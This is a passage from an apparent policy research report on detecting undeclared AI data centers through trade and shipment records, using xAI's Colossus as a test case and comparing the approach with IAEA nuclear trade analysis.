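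The other check compares the assumed transformer prices with the reported price of a substation. According to gentic.news, a weak source, xAI paid $35 million for the 150-megawatt substation. With the power factor and spare capacity assumed earlier, it needs 237 MVA of transformers. These would cost $21 million at the central price of $90 per kVA, leaving a plausible $14 million for breakers, foundations and labour. At the high price of about $500 per kVA, the transformers alone would cost $118 million, more than three times the reported price of the whole substation. If the $35 million is roughly right, the high price is much too high for grid-connection transformers.

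The known shipments were barely visible in the national totals. At the central price, transformers for 300 megawatts would cost about $85 million, or 0.3% of American transformer imports in 2025, and the shipments were spread over more than one year.

### Finding the shipments without the name

A search for "xAI" among the recipients would have missed these shipments, because the records listed the recipient as CTC Property. Anyone following the site closely could have learned that name in time. *XAI approved to lease 552 acres in Southwest Memphis for expansion* (Surrett, 2024) identified CTC Property as an affiliate of xAI on 4 October 2024, the month of the first known shipment. Teslarati reported that the same company had filed for the occupancy certificate at the Colossus site. *XAI plans to use natural gas turbines long-term* (Hardiman, 2025) reported that the company applied for air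 permits for the gas turbines in January 2025.

Finding any of those clues requires already knowing about the building in Memphis. An analyst looking for an unknown cluster would have to start from the transformers. They could take every bill of lading that describes a large transformer, add up the weight by recipient, and set aside the utilities, manufacturers and equipment dealers. A property company that had imported hundreds of tonnes of transformers would stand out, and a search for its name in company registers and local permits would lead to Colossus.

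This search is plausible, but nobody seems to have tried it without knowing the answer in advance, and the number of other odd names it would turn up is unknown. The Coalition cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that American utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. Utilities are easy to remove if the records name them, but some buy through dealers or construction firms. Solar and wind developers often set up a separate company for each project, with a name as uninformative as CTC Property. An analyst might have to look up anywhere from a dozen to several hundred such companies before reaching xAI's affiliate.

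A fair test would give the manifests up to December 2024 to someone who had never heard of CTC Property and count how many recipients they investigated before finding it. The cut-off matters because the evidence built up slowly. The eight shipments averaged 277 tonnes each, and a recipient of one such shipment is much less conspicuous than a recipient of eight. Oligarch Watch published its findings 13 months after the first shipment, when the affiliate's name had long been public.

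Even a correct name can go out of date. xAI bought a third building in the area in December 2025, which Musk said would bring its computing capacity to almost 2 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025). Scientific American reports that SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026. Equipment for the newer buildings may arrive under names with no visible connection to CTC Property.

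### What the shipment records leave out

Some of xAI's transformers may have come from Hyosung HICO, part of a South Korean group, which makes large transformers in Memphis, the same city as Colossus. *Hyosung HICO, Ltd. Expands U.S. Manufacturing Headquarters for Second Time* (Tennessee Department of Economic and Community Development, 2025) describes a $157 million expansion that will raise the company's capacity by half. *Elon Musk-founded xAI could purchase large order of transformers* (Surrett, 2025) reported in May 2025 that a big order was possible, and Oligarch Watch notes that xAI has publicised a purchase from Hyosung HICO. A transformer built in Memphis can reach Colossus by road without creating an import record. Any foreign steel or components in it would appear in import records under the manufacturer's name.

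Contractors hide the buyer even when the equipment is foreign. xAI rents most of its gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that about 400 of the 600 megawatts in Solaris' fleet were serving xAI in September 2025, and that xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts of the company's orders. If Solaris imported a turbine, the bill of lading would probably name Solaris or the manufacturer, not xAI. The turbine might have spent years at an oilfield before moving to Memphis. Solaris was also renting extra generators from other companies, and the import records for those would probably not name Solaris either.

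A search for transformers can miss a large amount of cooling equipment. By 22 August 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, enough to remove roughly 200 megawatts of heat. Oligarch Watch mentions only transformers in its account of CTC Property's imports. The chillers may have come from an American factory, through a contractor, or by truck from Mexico.

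The last possibility is a serious gap, because the manifests that data firms sell cover only ships, and trucks and trains carry much of the trade with Mexico and Canada. Mexico supplies 34.6% of American imports of AI-related cooling equipment, more than any other country, according to México, ¿Cómo Vamos?. It is also the largest foreign supplier of switchgear, with 40%, and of goods under heading 8504, with about 18%, according to the Coalition. National import totals include goods that cross by land, so a tester can measure how much of each category the ship records miss, but not who bought it.

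If CTC Property had asked customs to withhold its name, an analyst might still have seen the transformers, their weight and perhaps the Chinese shipper, but would have had no company to look up in Memphis. Grouping such records by shipper might show that one factory was sending many transformers to the United States, but many factories do that. CTC Property evidently left its name on eight shipments. Oligarch Watch says "at least" eight, so there may be others on which it withheld its name.

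## Scoring the results and applying them to undeclared facilities

A backtest produces a list of alarms, which the tester compares with the list of known clusters to count hits, misses and false alarms. The tester should write down the matching rules before running the test, because with loose enough rules they could match almost any alarm to some cluster.

### Matching alarms to clusters

The tester should score the boom, country and site questions separately, because the boom is easy to notice and a combined score could hide a complete failure to find sites.

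| Question | Hit | False alarm | Cases available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | Imports across many countries pass the threshold before the new sites start up | They pass it in years without an AI boom | One |
| Country | An analyst could read the alarm in the two years before energisation | An alarm in a negative control | Four countries, plus controls |
| Site | The right site is on a shortlist drawn from shipment records | Every other name on the shortlist | None done without knowing the answer |

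The two-year limit in the second row stops a 2021 alarm from counting as a hit for a cluster that opened in 2026, but some hits will still happen by chance. If a rule raises a false alarm in 10% of years, a two-year window has a 19% chance of containing at least one. A rule that responded only to noise would therefore have a 57% chance of scoring at least one hit in four countries.

An alarm that comes after energisation counts as a miss, but the tester should still record its negative warning time. Averaging the warning times of the hits alone would be misleading. Suppose the rule gives ten months' warning in one country and five in another, comes six months late in a third and never goes off in the fourth. The two hits average seven and a half months' warning, but the median for all four countries, with the one that had no alarm ranked last, is half a month late.

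### What four results can prove

A perfect score in four countries would be weak evidence that the rule finds most clusters. If the true hit rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of four hits in four is *p*⁴. Setting that equal to 5% gives a hit rate of 47%, which is the one-sided 95% lower bound. A rule that misses 53% of clusters would therefore still get a perfect score about one time in 20. With three hits in four, the lower bound falls to 25%. Showing with the same confidence that the true rate is above 90% would take 29 hits in a row.

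Four misses wouldn't prove much statistically either, since they leave an upper bound of 53% on the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate precisely because most countries have no large cluster and can serve as controls. With 29 control periods and no false alarms, the tester could be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%.

These bounds assume that the four countries are a random sample of the places where someone might build a cluster, but the test includes them because they have some of the best-known clusters in the world.

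Counting sites instead of countries would make the sample look larger without adding much evidence. Two sites in the UAE share a customs office, a set of HS codes and a baseline, and if their equipment arrives in the same year, one alarm scores two hits. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

*effective cases = sites ÷ (1 + (sites per country − 1) × correlation)*

Suppose the test has 12 sites, three in each country, and results within a country have a correlation of 0.8. The 12 sites then provide about as much information as 4.6 independent ones. If all 12 are hits, the lower bound on the hit rate is about 52%, compared with 78% if the sites were independent.

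### Why most alarms would be wrong

Even if the rule has a good hit rate, most of its alarms could be false, because undeclared facilities are presumably rare. As an invented example, suppose inspectors watch 100 countries for ten years, and 2% of the countries are building an undeclared facility in any given year. The rule catches 60% of these builds and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases.

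Of the 1,000 country-years, 20 contain a hidden build, and the rule flags 12 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980, so about 11% of the flagged country-years (12 of 110) contain a hidden build. If the rule doesn't flag a country-year, the chance of a hidden build falls from 2% to 0.9%, which is only mildly reassuring.

| Version | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
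|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Hit rate raised to 100% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Hidden builds in 20% of cases | 120 | 80 | 60% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every build, so the controls deserve at least as much effort as the famous clusters. The last row could describe countries that inspectors already suspect, perhaps because of a tip. An import alarm is much more likely to be correct there than in a country picked at random.

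### What to do with an alarm

A second source can make an alarm much more convincing if its mistakes have different causes. Suppose analysts search satellite images of every country that sets off the alarm. They confirm 70% of the hidden builds in those countries and wrongly identify a site in 5% of the false alarms. The search then confirms about eight of the 12 true alarms and five of the 98 false ones, so an alarm confirmed by imagery is right 63% of the time. However, the two methods together find only 42% of all hidden builds, compared with 60% for imports alone.

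Exporters' records of the same shipments would be a poor second source. A smelter's transformers, for example, appear in both the importing and exporting countries' statistics, so checking the exporters' records would repeat most of the mistakes made with the import records. If this check confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 80% of the false ones, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 11% to 12%.

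Electricity records are better, but they have some of the same weaknesses. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power much as data centers do. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A mine that size also needs transformers and cooling, so analysts could mistake it for a data center in customs records, electricity records and perhaps satellite images.

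Wasil and colleagues argue in general for layering methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. In the example, the import alarm is most useful for deciding where to look first. Searching images for all 1,000 country-years would find 14 hidden builds and produce 49 false leads. Searching only the 110 with an alarm would take a ninth of the work, find about eight hidden builds and produce five false leads.

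It would be reckless to accuse a government because of an alarm that is wrong 89% of the time, and after a few mistakes people would stop taking the alarms seriously. Asking the government where the transformers went would do much less harm if the alarm were false. If it can show inspectors a new smelter with the right equipment, the matter is probably closed; otherwise, they have a reason to ask for an inspection. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking declared data centers for hidden rooms, which would be a sensible early step after an alarm because the extra equipment might be inside a building that inspectors already visit.

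### Builders with a reason to hide

The main objection to the test is that the builders of the known clusters had no reason to conceal anything. Someone building an undeclared facility would try to keep its purchases out of the records, so a hit rate measured on public clusters may overstate how often import records would reveal undeclared ones.

The usual reply is that the operator of a hidden facility still has to obtain bulky equipment. Concealment can even increase the amount needed. For instance, a site that generates its own power to avoid the electricity company's attention needs turbines or engines.

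The reply is right about the equipment, but an import rule depends on the importing country's records, and a transformer can come from a local factory or existing stock. Some builders who weren't known to be hiding anything have left surprisingly little trace. The UAE's published figures could include at most 9% of the transformer imports expected for the Fujairah F3 power station, and the known shipments to xAI's affiliate included none of the chillers at Colossus 2.

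A tester can check the reply by calculating, for each type of equipment, what share of the equipment visible at a public site appears in the trade records. If that share is often low for builders who aren't trying to hide, the reply is doubtful even before accounting for concealment.

The tester can check the objection by removing part of a known cluster's imports from the data and running the rule again. The invented rule with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate illustrates the likely effect. If imports vary along a bell curve, those rates imply that a cluster adds about 1.5 standard deviations to imports.

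| Share of the cluster's imports missing from the records | Hit rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 11% |
| A quarter | 45% | 8% |
| Half | 30% | 6% |

Nobody knows which row would apply to a determined state. Builders who keep quiet for commercial reasons offer some evidence. The tester could compare clusters whose equipment arrived before the announcement with those whose equipment arrived after it. A similar hit rate in both groups would weaken the objection a little, although a company avoiding publicity puts much less effort into hiding than a government avoiding inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plays the violator. That team could alter old trade records, and analysts who didn't know what had been changed would then apply the rule.

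The objection also leaves out that, even without deception, a state's imports for large declared facilities may mask those for an undeclared one. Inspectors would have to subtract the declared sites' imports before looking for an excess. The earlier estimate for a declared one-gigawatt site on grid power runs from $150 million to $2,850 million. A hidden 200-megawatt site would add about $109 million, too little to distinguish from the uncertainty in that estimate. An agreement could largely solve this by requiring declared sites to show inspectors their equipment invoices.

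### How small a site each method can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden capacity. They expect finding hidden capacity to fail first as violations require less computing. The other two jobs deal with chips that inspectors already know about or can follow from the factory. Inspectors have to find a hidden site by its traces, and a smaller site leaves fewer of them.

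The number of places to check also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Estimates range from 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and from 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Larger facilities are easier to spot. A 10-megawatt facility can fit in 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a facility with one would stand out among buildings of its size.

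They estimate that most unconcealed facilities can be found if they have at least the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips. With active concealment, they think facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. They acknowledge that these estimates are uncertain and that concealment is under-investigated.

Comparing these limits with the minimum detectable build requires converting chip counts to facility power. Scher and Thiergart put the power of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, based on the server's data sheet. Adding networking and cooling at Epoch AI's ratios raises the total to roughly 207 megawatts. The import limits below are the earlier estimates for large transformers, except in the United States, where they cover the wider transformer group.

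| Limit | Facility power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, no concealment | 21 MW | 10,000 |
| Largest site that concealment might hide | 207 MW | 100,000 |
| Malaysian imports | 160–410 MW | 77,000–198,000 |
| Emirati imports | 470 MW | 227,000 |
| Saudi imports | 1,450 MW | 700,000 |
| American imports | 4,000–13,000 MW | 1.9–6.3 million |

Only the lowest Malaysian figure falls within the range that worries Koopmanschap and Barten. In the other cases, a site large enough to set off the import alarm would be larger than any they expect could be concealed. Import monitoring would work better in the hypothetical small economy described earlier, where annual imports vary by $8 million and the central import estimate puts the smallest detectable site at about 30 megawatts, or 14,000 chips.

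The satellite limit applies to a single site, while the import limit applies to everything a country builds in the period. Splitting a cluster across several sites, as the UAE may do, therefore weakens satellite monitoring more than import monitoring. This is the best argument for using both methods, although import monitoring helps only if the combined build is large enough to exceed its limit.

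Both methods become less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the 470 megawatts that might escape notice in Emirati imports would power about four times as much computing three years from now. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing needed for a violation. One of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which need about 33 kilowatts, too little to detect in any national import figure.

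They also point out that if an agreement tracks every new chip successfully, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins, because new chips can't reach a secret site later. Inspectors would be looking for existing facilities, so customs figures that arrive 17 months late would still be useful. Warning time would matter less, and the final, revised statistics would be the right ones to use.

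### What nuclear inspectors do with trade data

The closest precedent is the IAEA's use of trade data to look for secret nuclear programmes. The agency created its trade analysis unit in November 2004, after the discovery of Libya's secret weapons programme, according to *Unfair Trade* (2009) by Tarvainen, then head of the unit. The agency had noticed weak signs in Libya before the discovery but didn't know whether they were important. An import alarm that is right 11% of the time would leave inspectors with much the same uncertainty.

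Like the reply about bulky equipment, the unit's outreach programme assumes that a secret programme must buy things on the open market and will leave traces. It asks governments and companies for confidential details of refused exports and of enquiries that never led to a sale, rather than waiting for customs totals. By the end of 2007 it had approached some 20 states. For AI clusters, the equivalent would be the order enquiries that turbine and transformer makers receive years before delivery.

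The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has helped the IAEA use public trade statistics since 2007. In *Understanding nuclear trade*, Versino, Cojazzi and Contini describe a method that starts by matching each sensitive item to its HS codes. Their example is a pressure gauge for uranium enrichment plants, which shares a code with ordinary gauges. The sensitive kind costs around $1,000, so they take two years of monthly exports to one country and keep only the entries with an average price of $800 to $1,200. The remaining entries are a reason to ask what the goods were.

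Price works as a filter there because the sensitive gauge is a different product from the ordinary one. A data center's 100-MVA transformer is much the same machine as a utility's and costs about the same, so a price filter wouldn't separate them.

The Joint Research Centre's *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* deals with broad trade codes by estimating the probability that trade under each code is the controlled item. This method would transfer well to AI. In the earlier central estimate, data centers accounted for 8% of the rise in American transformer imports, and an analyst could estimate a similar share for each code and country.

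The IAEA treats trade analysis as one source among several. In 2017, its analysts produced about 90 trade reports for the groups that evaluate each state, according to *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018). *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Versino, Marinova and colleagues, 2018) describes using public statistics to judge what a country's industry could make or buy. That is a broader and easier question than whether the country has a secret plant.

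The wider safeguards record has the same small-sample problem as the four-country test. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. If a system had caught all three of three attempts, the lower bound on its true hit rate would be 37%. Older safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

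### Two tests against past cases

Researchers have tested trade data more extensively in the nuclear field than in AI. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports a two-year pilot that used bills of lading to look for companies buying for nuclear weapons programmes. Screening shipments by product code was little use for finding new suspects because the codes were too broad. This is evidence against using the equipment basket to identify a buyer.

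Starting from known companies worked better. Analysts took 55 Pakistani companies that the American and Japanese governments had already named, found their foreign suppliers, then looked for other Pakistani companies buying from the same suppliers. They identified 3,080 new companies of concern, and the United States later put at least six of them on its export control list.

The researchers also trained a model on ordinary trade to flag unusual shipments. From 4.3 million records, it produced 50 leads for experts to review. At least four of these (8%) were companies later added to the American list. Some of the others may also have been correct, since a government doesn't list every company it suspects. The pilot's overall hit rate is unknown because nobody knows how many front companies it missed. The researchers left the effect of countermeasures to future work.

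AI inspectors have no list of known violators, so they could start with factories that supplied public clusters, such as those that shipped transformers to xAI's affiliate, and check who else buys from those factories. This would work better for large turbines than for transformers, because a transformer factory has many ordinary customers.

*Investigation of a data-driven hybrid machine learning model for nuclear proliferation risk* (2026) comes closest to a full backtest. Its model combined trade data by HS code with political and economic data for 148 countries from 1939 to 2012. It used rolling windows of data to estimate each country's annual progress towards nuclear weapons, and converted unusual results into a yearly probability of alarm. On average, the alarm came 1.14 years before the historical event.

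The model's F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.65 out of 1. This means that both rates were at least 48%, whereas only 11% of alarms were correct in the invented example. The model also had an ROC-AUC of 0.99, which means that it almost always ranked a year with an event above a year without one. When events are rare, however, a model can rank years this well and still raise many false alarms.

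The comparison with AI clusters fails in several places. The model predicted stages of a national weapons programme, which develops over years and has political causes, whereas an import rule has to detect a building project. Its strongest trade signals after 1995 came from goods related to uranium centrifuges, and these goods are far more specialised than transformers. The Harmonized System only took effect in 1988, so unless the researchers converted older records, trade under its codes covers at most the last third of the period. If the 1.14 years of warning are counted from when the trade took place, a 17-month publication delay like the UAE's would be longer than the warning itself.

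Choosing codes by how well they predict past cases brings back the problem of hindsight. Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, found that trade data helped predict proliferation risk. The most informative code was for signalling explosives, and the code for plastic pipes was also important. An engineer listing a nuclear programme's needs in advance would probably not have put signalling explosives first, so the ranking may partly reflect chance patterns in a small number of past cases.

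When a model combines trade and political data, it is also hard to tell how much the trade data contributed. Running the model with and without the trade data and comparing the scores would show this. A backtest on AI clusters should make the same comparison, using public announcements and electricity data as the baseline, and count only the hits that the import figures add.
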